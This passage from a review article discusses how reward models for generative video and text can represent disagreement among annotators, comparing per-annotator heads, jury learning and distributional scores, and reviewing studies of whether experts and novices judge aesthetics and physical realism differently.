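where h(x) is a list of features that the shared body extracts from clip x, and w_k is the list of weights that annotator k gives them. If the features were beauty and physics, each head would hold one annotator's weights for the two, as in the earlier example of different standards.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 social-media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, about three per post. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model finds. The heads' majority vote predicted the human majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Eighteen separate models reached only 53.5, because some had little training data. Sharing the body solved most of that problem and added less than two minutes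 to a training run of about 20 minutes.

The results were less clear on a collection of Reddit posts in which 82 annotators had marked six emotions. The separate heads did better than the ordinary model on two emotions and worse on four. After the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, the heads did better on four and worse on two, though the ranges of results still overlapped. This suggests a head needs many labels from its annotator. PhyGround's annotators rated only about 13 clips each, far too few for a separate head. A head also can't predict the judgement of someone who contributed no training labels.

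Jury learning, which Gordon and others introduced in 2022, makes better use of annotators who contribute few labels. Xu and Jurgens group it with models that represent each annotator by an embedding, a short list of learned numbers, instead of a separate head. Jury learning combines the annotator's embedding with embeddings of the item and of the annotator's demographic groups to predict how that person would vote. Developers then choose the make-up of a jury and use its predicted verdict.

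The three pairs above show when the choice of jury can change the result. Suppose a model has learned that 86% of novices and no experts prefer A in the second pair. A jury of nine novices and three experts should favour A by about eight votes to four, and a jury of seven novices and five experts should split about evenly. If more than five of the twelve jurors are experts, B should win. In the first pair, A wins with any jury. By comparing juries, developers can see which decisions depend on who is on the jury.

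### Scores with a spread

Another approach gives each output a range of scores. Siththaranjan and others proposed distributional preference learning in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues tested a version of it. The model predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each output, and the difference between two outputs follows a normal distribution:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Someone who likes one answer tends to like a similar one, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. Siththaranjan and colleagues set ρ to zero. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of up to 0.5 points as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference.

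Suppose A's mean is half a point higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 48% of annotators should call the pair a tie, another 48% should slightly prefer A, and almost nobody should prefer B. With a standard deviation of 3, 37% should strongly prefer A and 25% should strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model that learned only the difference in means would predict the same gap in both cases.

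Votes that record only the winner contain little information about this spread. In the earlier method, the chance of preferring A depends on the mean difference divided by the standard deviation, so a mean difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 predicts the same votes as a mean difference of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 3. Recording how strong each preference was can distinguish the two cases. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues' version, which uses preference strength and ties, did better than the earlier method.

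Their distributional models chose the preferred answer about as often as ordinary reward models did, and raised the AUROC for finding divided pairs by 0.16, from just under 0.5. When comparing a divided pair with an agreed one, they still rank the two in the wrong order more than a third of the time. They also predict only that people will disagree, not which people. Developers who want to know whether the split is between experts and novices still need annotator-level labels.

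### Whether groups predict individual labels

Identifying an annotator's group is easier than collecting hundreds of labels from each person, so it matters how well group membership predicts a person's labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on learning from disagreement. Teams predicted the vote shares and the individual labels in four collections of text. The tasks were to rate sarcasm, detect irony, decide whether two questions meant the same thing, and decide whether one sentence followed from another.

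The three best systems all predicted individual labels, then combined them into vote shares. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which gave a language model examples of an annotator's past labels and had it predict the next one. The winning team used a similar method and found that past labels brought large gains, while demographic details such as age and gender had a negligible effect. But another team improved a smaller model with demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity.

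Individual annotators' labels were easier to predict on some tasks than on others. On sarcasm, the winning system's predictions were off by an average of 16% of the scale's range, compared with 24% for always giving the most common rating. On irony, it got 28.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that simple rule on irony. Results were much stronger on the two collections in which the same four people had labelled every item, though the best systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which may account for part of the gain. Every annotator in the tests had appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well the systems would predict new annotators' labels.

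Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found group attributes more useful. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts, a network made of several specialised subnetworks called "experts". It uses the text, the annotator's identity and demographic details to choose two or three subnetworks, which together predict the annotator's rating.

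DEM-MoE did well on three of five collections, those covering toxic comments, offensive comments and doctors' communication with patients. On toxic comments, it beat all the other models, including jury learning, for every demographic group. On politeness, it only matched the best models for some groups, and on the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographics predicted little, a language model did better. DEM-MoE also had information about who most of the annotators were, so its success doesn't measure the value of demographics alone. In four of the five collections, at least 85% of the annotators appeared in both training and testing.

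Xu and colleagues also had language models rate items as if they were people from different demographic groups. Adding these ratings to the training data helped on some datasets but not on doctors' communication, where ratings depend heavily on personal experience.

The earlier research that Fleisig and colleagues review is similarly mixed. One study of hate speech found that race helped to predict annotators' labels but gender and education didn't. People's use of social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem were much more informative. These attributes are closer to the task than age or gender, so training in the subject being judged might also be more informative. None of these studies tests that directly, since general education isn't expertise in film or mechanics.

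Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, inferring an individual's judgement from a group's average. Suppose a panel is half experts and half novices, and 70% of the experts and 45% of the novices prefer clip B to clip A. A model that always predicts B is right 57.5% of the time. A model that uses each annotator's group, predicting B for experts and A for novices, is right 62.5% of the time. The 25-point difference between the groups therefore improves predictions for individuals by only five points.

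### One output still has to win

A critic might reply that all this detail only delays the hard part. A generator shows a user one video, and the methods used to train it usually need one score for each output. Someone therefore has to combine the annotators' judgements in the end. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues accept this and recommend delaying the step until the final stage, when the application can determine how to do it. The combined score might be

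R(x) = Σ_k w_k r_k(x)

where w_k is now the weight that the developers give to annotator k's standard.

Pooling scores still involves choosing how much weight to give expertise. In the earlier example, clip A scored 2.4 and clip B 1.6 by the novice standard, and they scored 1.4 and 2.6 by the expert standard. Clip A wins if the expert standard's weight is below 0.4, and clip B wins if it is above 0.4. Averaging the scores of seven novices and three experts gives the expert standard a weight of 0.3, so A wins because of the panel's makeup. With separate scores, the developers could choose a weight of 0.1 for the cartoon studio and 0.8 for the physics teacher, and anyone could see and dispute those weights. The developers could also change them without collecting new scores.

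Conflicting judgements don't always have to be resolved immediately. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing pairs on which annotators disagree from training or handling them separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues propose sending posts to a human moderator when the model's predictions for individual annotators disagree. In their hate-speech data, the variance among these predictions averaged 0.17 when the majority prediction was wrong and 0.05 when it was right, so higher variance was a useful warning of error.

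Choosing the weights openly can still be difficult, because different people's scores don't share a natural unit. Bradley–Terry scores spread further apart when an annotator chooses more consistently. If the expert's scores were twice as far apart for that reason, clip B would win at any expert weight above 0.25, so it would now win at the panel's weight of 0.3. Developers can rescale everyone's scores to the same spread, but then they are deciding that a consistent annotator should have no more influence than an erratic one.

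Keeping every judgement also keeps the mistakes. A novice who believes that objects fall at a steady speed is wrong about physics, and giving that belief its own output head doesn't make it a matter of taste. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Fleisig and colleagues mention a partial solution, which is to include control items on which no reasonable disagreement seems possible. This has the same limits as testing annotators on gold items.

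Developers face the same choice of weights when they evaluate a model. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Barbara Plank notes that most perspectivist work still tests models against averaged labels. A model that gave the expert standard a weight of 0.8 would lose points on such a test whenever it agreed with the experts against a novice majority. The developers who built it for physics lessons would need to test it against physics teachers' judgements instead.

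## Do experts and novices differ systematically on aesthetics?

Developers who weight expert judgements separately assume that experts share a standard and that novices have a different one. Researchers can't check a judgement of beauty against footage of real objects, as they can a judgement about physics, so the evidence has to come from patterns in the judgements themselves.

If the disagreement depends on expertise, an annotator's training should help predict which item they prefer, and experts should agree with each other more than with novices. Higher agreement among experts isn't enough on its own to show this, because more accurate annotators agree more often even when everyone shares one standard.

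A reversal of preferences is stronger evidence of a systematic difference. If 80% of experts prefer story A and 65% of novices prefer story B, an expert and a novice agree only 41% of the time, which is less than the 50% expected by chance. Random error can't produce a reversal, and on a question of taste it makes little sense to say that most novices are wrong.

### Two readers who notice the same things

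Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, describe each reader as a set of weights on measurable features of a text. Reader j's score for story i is

U_j(x_i) = Σ_f w_jf x_if

where x_if is how much of feature f the story has and w_jf is how much the reader cares about it. Suppose a casual reader and a critic perceive the readability and variety of theme of two stories identically, but weight them as the novice and the expert weighted beauty and physics in the cup clips: 0.7 and 0.3 for the casual reader, 0.2 and 0.8 for the critic.

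| | Readability | Variety of theme | Casual reader's score | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Story B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Story A leads by 0.5 on readability and story B leads by 0.5 on variety, so each reader prefers the story that scores higher on the feature they care about more. Averaging their scores would put B ahead by 0.05, a margin that matches neither reader's scores.

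### Lay readers and critics in five collections

Marco and colleagues estimated such weights for 101 readers of 1,471 texts in five public collections, each containing both human and AI writing. For each collection, the table shows the cluster into which most readers fell and, where the article's discussion of the collections states it, the share of comparisons in which readers favoured the AI text.

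| Collection | Texts | Readers | AI text favoured | Main cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 122 short film synopses | 68 business students | 58% | Surface-focused |
| HANNA | 1,056 stories | 10 crowdworkers | – | Surface-focused |
| Confederacy | 65 comic stories | 10 creative-writing students | 23% | Mixed |
| Pron vs Prompt | 180 longer film synopses | 6 critics | 13% | Holistic |
| TTCW | 48 short stories | 7 critics and writers | 2% | Holistic |

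The researchers calculated 17 features of each text, such as average sentence length and how much the emotional tone varies. They added up each reader's ratings of a text and rescaled the totals from 0 to 1. For each pair of texts that a reader had scored differently, they recorded the differences in features and which text had the higher score.

They then trained one random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, per reader to predict that reader's winners. The forests did better than logistic regression, which suggests that readers don't simply add up features as the formula implies. For each forest, the researchers listed the importance of every feature, meaning how much it helped to separate winners from losers. A clustering algorithm sorted the 101 lists into two groups without using information about the readers' backgrounds.

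For the surface-focused group, the important features included sentence length, grammatical complexity, range of vocabulary and readability. The AI synopses that the business students tended to prefer had longer sentences (28 words versus 25) and more complex grammar than the human ones, but scored as easier to read.

The features for the holistic group included variety of topic, variation in sentence length, range of rhetorical devices and emotional tone. The critics preferred synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron to GPT-4's. Pron's were nearly neutral in tone on average but varied a lot, while GPT-4's were steadily positive. Neighbouring sentences in Pron's synopses were also less alike in meaning, and Marco and colleagues think the critics' preference may reflect a taste for less predictable writing.

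Marco and colleagues call the link between the clusters and expertise strong, but they show it in a chart and don't give a coefficient. The expert data also come from only 13 people. A bigger problem is that no text had both lay readers and critics, so the clusters may reflect differences between the collections of texts. A feature can only be important if it varies between the preferred and rejected texts, and a synopsis of about 80 words leaves little room for several topics or changes of mood. In TTCW, the critics nearly always preferred the human story, so any feature that separated human from AI writing would have looked important to them. Business students might have produced similar feature importances if they had read the same stories.

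Importances also don't show whether a reader likes or dislikes a feature. A reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them can have identical lists, so Marco and colleagues had to infer what each group liked from the average features of the texts it favoured. At least one of those averages is wrong. They report an average lexical diversity of −646 for the human synopses in SLM, but they define lexical diversity as the number of words divided by a count of text segments, which can't be negative. That error leaves little reason to believe surface-focused readers reward a wide vocabulary.

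### Trained writers and general readers on the same excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared experts and general readers on the same texts, which avoids the main weakness of the five collections. The experts were 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees.

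Each pair contained one human and one AI excerpt of up to 450 words, both imitating the same well-known author. Readers didn't know which was which. They chose either the better-written excerpt or the one that better captured the author's style, which they judged against a passage by the real author. In 150 pairs, the AI excerpt came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and 20 sample passages. In another 90, it came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on the author's complete works. These models are now old, so the preferences may not carry over to current ones.

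The researchers report odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio above 1 favours the AI excerpt. Because every vote for one excerpt is a vote against the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look stronger than the vote shares do. If readers choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, the odds are 2.85 for the AI excerpt and 0.35 for the human one, so the ratio is about 8. The table shows each ratio with its 95% confidence interval and the share of votes for the AI excerpt that it implies.

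| | Trained writers: odds ratio | AI share | General readers: odds ratio | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted AI | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% |
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |

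When judging the quality of prompted AI text against human writing, trained writers chose the human excerpt almost three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI excerpt. After fine-tuning, majorities of both groups preferred the same kind of excerpt, and the gap between the groups shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12, which was still statistically significant. How far the groups differ therefore depends on what they are comparing, and the expert standard isn't simply the reverse of the novice one.

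Trained writers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two annotators. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 for the writers and 0.08 for general readers. These values imply that two general readers agreed on roughly 55% of pairs and two writers on at least 70%. On the quality of fine-tuned text, the kappas were 0.67 and 0.12. The main results don't include how often a writer agreed with a general reader. If their choices had depended only on each group's overall leaning, a writer and a general reader would have agreed on about 47% of the prompted pairs.

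Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) found a similar difference in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. They had 10 experts and 106 non-experts rate the creativity of 205 poems. The non-experts agreed poorly with each other, and the correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.22.

### Designers and painters judging generated images

Professional designers don't show the same agreement. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten designers with 4 to 10 years' experience judged generated posters, logos, flyers and similar work. Two panels of five ranked the outputs of four image generators, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria.

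Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the image contained the text the brief asked for, so two designers agreed on 55% to 61% of pairs on average. By the same measure, crowdworkers comparing photograph-like images in an older dataset agreed on about 65%. Zhu and colleagues also cite DesignPref, in which 20 designers compared user interfaces and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25.

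The designers might still have belonged to camps with different standards. Zhu and colleagues rule this out because majority preferences rarely formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They argue that camps would produce more cycles than random rankings do, and all nine criteria had fewer. That may be true of many small camps, but not of two. If a panel of five splits into two camps whose members all rank the same way, the larger camp has at least three votes, so it wins every comparison and no cycle can form. One designer in each panel was also a consistent outlier, and the rankings don't show whether those two designers were careless or had a different standard.

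*TASTE* had no novice annotators, so its closest comparison is between designers and models trained on other people's preferences. The best of nine existing models matched the designers' majority on 54.3% of pairs, while a small model trained on the designers' rankings reached 61.1%. This is weak evidence that designers' preferences differ from other people's, because the best existing model was also trained on a different kind of image, which could explain some of the gap.

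*Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* (Qin, Chai and Zhong, 2026) did have both groups rate the same generated images. Sixty people trained in ink painting and 60 with no art training viewed 20 AI-generated paintings, 20 traditional works and 20 digital works by human artists. Participants didn't know the origin of any image. The table gives average ratings of the AI-generated paintings on a scale from 0 to 100.

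| Quality rated | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Innovativeness | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Cultural authenticity | 38.6 | 50.2 |
| Cultural resonance | 42.6 | 54.1 |

The groups gave nearly identical ratings for expressiveness and innovativeness, but the trained viewers gave much lower ratings for authenticity and cultural resonance, though only for the AI-generated paintings. The authenticity scale measures how connected a work feels to the ink-painting tradition, which people with years of practice should know more about. None of the scales measured how much people liked a painting, so the results don't show which images either group preferred.

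The sizes of these effects are also a reason for caution. The gap in authenticity ratings is about 2.9 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Participants within each group differed from one another by only three to five points, which is surprisingly little for ratings of art. The two groups may have rated expressiveness similarly partly because of how the researchers chose the images. Two ink-painting experts had discarded 240 of the 300 generated paintings for obvious faults, and may have removed some that trained viewers would have marked down more than untrained viewers would. In Han and colleagues' research on generated video, the art experts had no novice counterparts, so their labels can't show whether experts and novices differ.

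### Familiarity, professional fashion and the question asked

Trained and untrained people may rate art differently for reasons other than skill. In *Who made the paintings*, Gu and Li (2022) showed paintings by human artists to 143 people with art training and 156 without. They told some participants that famous artists had made the paintings and others that an AI system had. On average, trained people rated their liking of the paintings at 70.5 out of 100 when they thought an artist had made them and 59.8 when they thought AI had. Untrained people gave 69.3 and 67.4. Since the paintings were the same, the trained group's lower ratings reflect an attitude to AI. However, the evidence that the two groups reacted differently is weak (p = 0.049), and this difference accounted for only about 1% of the relevant variance.

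Chakrabarty and colleagues hid who had written each excerpt, but trained writers may have guessed. The higher a prompted excerpt scored on an AI-detection program, the less often these writers chose it. This link was much weaker among general readers. The program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which fits the change in the writers' preferences. The writers may have been responding to bad writing that is typical of AI, or they may have recognised AI text and marked it down for that reason. Clichés explained 16% of the link between the program's scores and the writers' choices, so most of it remains unexplained.

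People may learn to notice such habits through exposure to AI writing rather than literary training. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are good at detecting AI-generated text. A novice who reads a lot of AI prose might come to dislike the same phrases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record how much AI writing each participant reads.

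Familiarity could also explain another of Gu and Li's results. Trained participants preferred Western-style paintings to Chinese-style ones (67.1 against 63.2), while untrained participants preferred the Chinese style (69.7 against 67.0). All the participants were in China. Art school may have taught students to see more in Western paintings, made those paintings more familiar, or taught students what their teachers admire.

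Professional fashion could also plausibly explain the trained writers' agreement. They came from similar programmes and had written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own. Workshop habits could make them write and judge alike. Their preference for fine-tuned AI text is evidence against simple loyalty to colleagues, but it doesn't rule out fashion, because the fine-tuned models imitated prize-winning authors whom such programmes may hold up as examples.

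*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein et al., 2008) analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings. Untrained drinkers enjoyed expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, while people with wine training seemed to enjoy them more. Training may have taught them to detect qualities that cost money to produce, or to enjoy what the wine trade values. We can't use price to tell which explanation is right, because it partly reflects the trade's opinion.

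Experts and novices may also interpret the same question differently. When researchers ask which excerpt is better written, a writer may think about craft and a general reader about enjoyment. Both could agree that a passage is full of clichés and easy to read but disagree about whether it is the better one. The results partly fit this explanation. When readers judged style against a passage by the real author, the gap between the groups was smaller, at 22 points for prompted text and 6 for fine-tuned text. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study also agreed most about whether the requested text had appeared correctly. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking separately which excerpt people enjoyed more and which showed more skill.

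### Individual taste and the share left for expertise

Many differences in taste have nothing to do with training. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* distinguishes shared taste, which makes people agree about what is beautiful, from private taste, which grows out of each person's own experiences. Expertise adds a part that members of one group have in common:

rating = shared taste + group taste + private taste + error

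Repeated ratings of the same items help separate private taste from error, but researchers who ignore raters' training will mistake taste shared within a group, such as experts, for private taste.

One measure of shared taste is the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. In *On the beauty of vases*, the mean correlation was 0.64, so the others' average predicted about 41% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. People tend to agree more about simple shapes than about works of art. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies commonly find that individual differences explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgements.

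How much people agree on aesthetics depends on what they are judging. According to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, Vessel and Rubin found that each person's preferences were consistent, but people agreed little with each other. They agreed much more about real-world images than about abstract ones, which Vessel and Rubin attributed to the shared meanings of familiar scenes. In 2018, Vessel and colleagues found that people agree more about faces and landscapes than about architecture and artworks. Generated videos of everyday scenes may therefore produce more agreement than generated abstract art, whoever judges them.

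Experts may agree with each other partly because their ratings contain less error. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* describes research in which art experts and laypeople rated the complexity of artworks on two occasions, and the experts' ratings were far more consistent. Experts may also rate beauty more consistently, though that is a different judgment.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much expertise matters in a hypothetical panel of equal numbers of trained writers and general readers, who each choose the better-written excerpt in each pair. The table shows how often the overall majority's choice would correctly predict a panel member's choice, and how often the majority choice within that member's group would. It also gives low and high estimates of the share of variance in choices that expertise explains.

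| AI text | Prediction without knowing the group | Prediction knowing the group | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 58% | 65% | 10% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned | 64% | 64% | 2% | 22% |

By these estimates, expertise explains between 2% and 22% of the variation in judgements of prose quality, and individual taste, error and shared judgements of particular pairs explain the rest. The 2% estimate counts only each group's overall preference for or against AI text. It may be too low, because the writers also agreed about which AI excerpts were better, and general readers may not have shared those judgements. The 22% estimate assumes that the two groups' opinions of individual pairs were unrelated. The true figure would be higher only if the groups tended to like opposite excerpts.

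Expertise can therefore reverse the majority preference even though it poorly predicts what any one person will choose. The estimate comes from a single experiment with 28 expert writers, and it may be too high for images if designers agree as little elsewhere as they did in *TASTE*. It also includes any effects of familiarity and professional fashion, because the expert writers differed from general readers in both.

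## Do experts and novices differ systematically on physics?

If ten annotators split seven to three on which of two cups falls the way real cups fall, at least three of them are wrong, or seven if the minority is right. Disagreement about which of two excerpts is better written doesn't imply an error in the same way, because the annotators may all be right by their own standards.

Developers can check whether a cup in a video falls realistically by measuring its fall. A cup dropped from 1.2 metres lands after about half a second, or 12 frames at 24 frames a second. After six frames, a real cup has fallen 30 centimetres, while a cup that moves at constant speed and lands at the same moment has fallen 60.

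For a reward model, it matters who makes these errors and whether annotators make them on the same clips. If novices are right 65% of the time on every clip and err independently, a majority vote of nine is right 83% of the time. Suppose instead they are right 90% of the time on 70% of the clips and 7% of the time on the rest, where a misconception misleads them. Their average accuracy is still 65%, but the majority is right on only 70% of the clips, and adding novices won't help with the others.

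### Drawing a path and watching one

Psychologists have long known that people share some wrong beliefs about motion. In 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the paths of moving objects, such as a ball that rolls out of a curved tube. The ball travels in a straight line after it leaves the tube because nothing pushes it sideways. More than half of the students had misconceptions about such problems, including many who had taken physics courses. A common mistake was to draw the ball still curving after it left the tube. The errors were mostly in the same direction, whereas careless errors would have varied. The physicist Orzel, in *Resistance to Science and Overthinking*, calls the belief behind this mistake Aristotelian and says it is long familiar to people who teach physics.

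Annotators watch a motion instead of drawing it, which can be easier. In 1992, Mary Kaiser and colleagues compared people's judgements of still pictures and animations. Animation made the judgements more accurate when only one aspect of the motion mattered, such as the path of a small object, but not when several mattered together, as with a spinning top, whose rotation affects how it tilts. Drawing experiments may therefore overstate how often novices would accept a wrong path in a video.

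In 2001, Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty compared people's answers to explicit questions about motion with their quick judgements of where a moving object had been when it disappeared. Physics experts gave Newtonian answers to the questions, but their quick judgements, like those of novices, fitted the older idea that a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. This suggests that physics training changes people's considered answers more than their immediate reactions.

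### Films of falling balls

Judging short films of falling balls is the laboratory task closest to annotating video. Time's *Brilliant* describes an experiment by Laura-Ann Petitto and Kevin Dunbar on students advanced in physics and students who knew very little about it. A scanner recorded the students' brain activity while they watched two films. In the "Newtonian" film, two balls of apparently different mass landed at the same time. In the "naive" film, the larger ball landed first.

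In a 2007 discussion of the results, Dunbar and colleagues focused on the anterior cingulate cortex, an area that researchers associate with noticing errors and conflict. It responded more to the naive film in the physics students and more to the Newtonian film in the untrained students, which suggests that each group's brains registered the other group's normal film as odd.

If untrained annotators voted in line with that response, they would mark a correct video as wrong. This is worse for a reward model than missing a fault, because the model would learn from their votes to penalise correct physics.

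However, a viewer's brain response can differ from their final judgment, because someone can be surprised by a film, think about it and still give the right answer. The anterior cingulate cortex also responds to many things besides physical errors, so its activity is only indirect evidence of what a viewer believes.

In 2015, Lorie-Marlène Brault Foisy and colleagues showed similar films to physics experts and novices. When judging films that matched the misconception, the experts showed more activity than the novices in brain areas linked to holding back a response. The researchers concluded that the experts still had the misconception and were suppressing it. This conclusion remains unconfirmed, because most brain-imaging studies of this question have found no activity that passes the usual correction for testing many brain areas at once.

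Speed and accuracy are closer to what developers get from annotators. Dumontheil, Brookman Byrne and colleagues review experiments in which people were slower and less accurate at judging cases where intuition conflicts with science than cases where the two agree. For example, intuition conflicts with science when a heavy and a light ball fall at the same speed, but agrees with it when the balls are equally heavy.

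Even long training doesn't remove this difficulty. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* tested 25 physicists, who were also slower and less accurate when they judged statements involving naive ideas about science. The researchers note in *What happens to naive ideas in an experts’ mind?* that one might have expected physicists to have replaced their naive ideas altogether. The result may not carry over exactly from statements to films. Still, paying experts by the clip encourages them to hurry, so developers who do this may lose some of the accuracy they hired the experts for.

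The falling balls also show that physics questions can need careful wording. If someone drops a steel ball and a table-tennis ball from two metres, air resistance delays the lighter ball by roughly 0.03 seconds, which is less than one frame at 24 frames a second, so the two should appear to land together. If the lighter object is a feather, the heavier one does land first, as a novice would expect. Experts have an advantage partly because they know when air resistance matters.

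### Viewers and experts in Physion-Eval

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements of generated video from untrained viewers and people with physics training. The study started from 2,486 real videos and used five generators to make new versions, each from a real video's opening frame and caption. Some videos showed a scene from outside (the exocentric view), and others showed kitchen tasks through the eyes of the person doing them (the egocentric view).

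Sixteen untrained viewers made more than 12,000 judgements. Half of their clips were real, and the other half were generated clips that the researchers had already selected because they contained clear physical glitches. Viewers were to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch. Zhang and colleagues measured performance with Youden's J:

J = share of real clips called realistic − share of generated clips called realistic

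J is 0% for a viewer who can't tell real clips from glitched ones and 100% for a perfect viewer. Since half the clips were real, accuracy is (1 + J)/2. Estimating how many glitches viewers noticed also requires knowing how often they rejected real clips. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that they rejected 10% of them.

| View | J, lowest to highest generator | Accuracy | Glitches noticed |
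|---|---|---|---|
| Exocentric | 24.9–37.1% | 62–69% | 35–47% |
| Egocentric | 48.4–61.8% | 74–81% | 58–72% |

Zhang and colleagues say that untrained people detect these glitches reliably. The untrained viewers did better than the best AI judges, which reached a J of 19.1% on exocentric clips and 9.8% on egocentric ones. But if the 10% assumption is about right, the viewers missed more than half of the exocentric glitches, even though the researchers had chosen clear ones. They probably missed some because they were told to let ambiguous clips pass.

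The experts were 90 people with STEM degrees and some undergraduate physics. After six training sessions, they looked for glitches in the generated videos using slow-motion playback. Two of them annotated each video independently, and a more senior annotator reviewed their work and settled disagreements. They found at least one glitch in 83.3% of exocentric and 93.5% of egocentric videos. The dataset includes 10,990 of their explanations, covering 22 categories of physical scene, such as liquids flowing or objects breaking.

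The experts' 83.3% and the viewers' 25–37% don't show that experts see far more, because the two groups did different tasks on different sets of clips. The experts' figure measures how often the generators failed, while J measures how well viewers could separate real clips from ones already known to contain a glitch. An annotator who flagged every video would have scored 100% on the experts' measure and 0% on the viewers'. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the experts would have found a "glitch" in real footage.

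The results suggest that careful inspection finds glitches that untrained viewers miss. They don't show that knowledge of physics is the reason, because the experts also had slow motion, practice and a colleague to correct them. To separate these causes, researchers could show both groups the same mixture of real and generated clips, at normal speed and in slow motion. If novices with slow motion did as well as the experts, developers could give novices better playback software instead of hiring physicists.

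Untrained viewers did better on exocentric scenes with rigid or deformable objects than on scenes involving light or heat. Zhang and colleagues think the processes in the light and heat scenes are harder to see or take more expertise to judge. Most people have handled thousands of solid objects but have never checked whether a reflection is in the right place. Another possible reason is that the generators made smaller errors in the scenes with light or heat.

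The data also don't show whether the viewers made errors on the same clips. Their accuracy on exocentric clips is close to the 65% in the example above, where the majority of nine votes was right on either 83% or 70% of clips, depending on how the errors were distributed. Determining which case applies here would require the votes on each clip, but the published results are averages. PhyGround's pooled ratings can't answer the question either.

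### When a physical fact becomes a rating

Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, found that raters agreed slightly less about physics than about actions or objects, though one might expect more agreement if physics has right answers. In a pilot for their FinePhyEval dataset, six students rated 50 generated videos from 1 to 5, with three ratings per video. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.635 for whether the right actions happened, 0.588 for whether the right objects appeared, and 0.543 for physics.

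The gaps are small for 50 videos, but the intraclass correlation for the mean of three ratings was also lowest for physics, at 0.773, compared with 0.875 for actions and 0.889 for objects. Pothiraj and colleagues say that ratings became more opinionated when a video broke physical laws. They didn't compare students by training, so the figures don't directly show whether experts and novices differ.

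The rating scale is one possible explanation. Two students can both see that a ball bounces strangely, yet one gives the video a 4 because the rest of the scene looks fine and the other gives it a 2. They disagree only about how serious the strange bounce is, which is closer to the disagreements about quality in the previous section. A split vote shows that some annotators are wrong only if they answered a factual question, such as whether the ball gained height after it bounced.

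*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses questions of this kind. For a video of someone slicing a tomato, the questions are whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato then separates. Replacing these questions with a general one about whether the video was physically plausible reduced the accuracy of three AI judges to about 50%. Some of that drop comes from the test's design. The correct answers were balanced between yes and no, so a judge that gave the same general verdict for every question about a video would score about 50%, however good the verdict was.

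Annotators may also disagree because they assume different conditions. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with generated videos of robots. Some prompts described a property that the opening image didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot. An annotator gave each video two scores from 1 to 4, one for whether the visible motion was plausible and one for whether the outcome reflected the stated property. The table counts a 3 or 4 as a yes.

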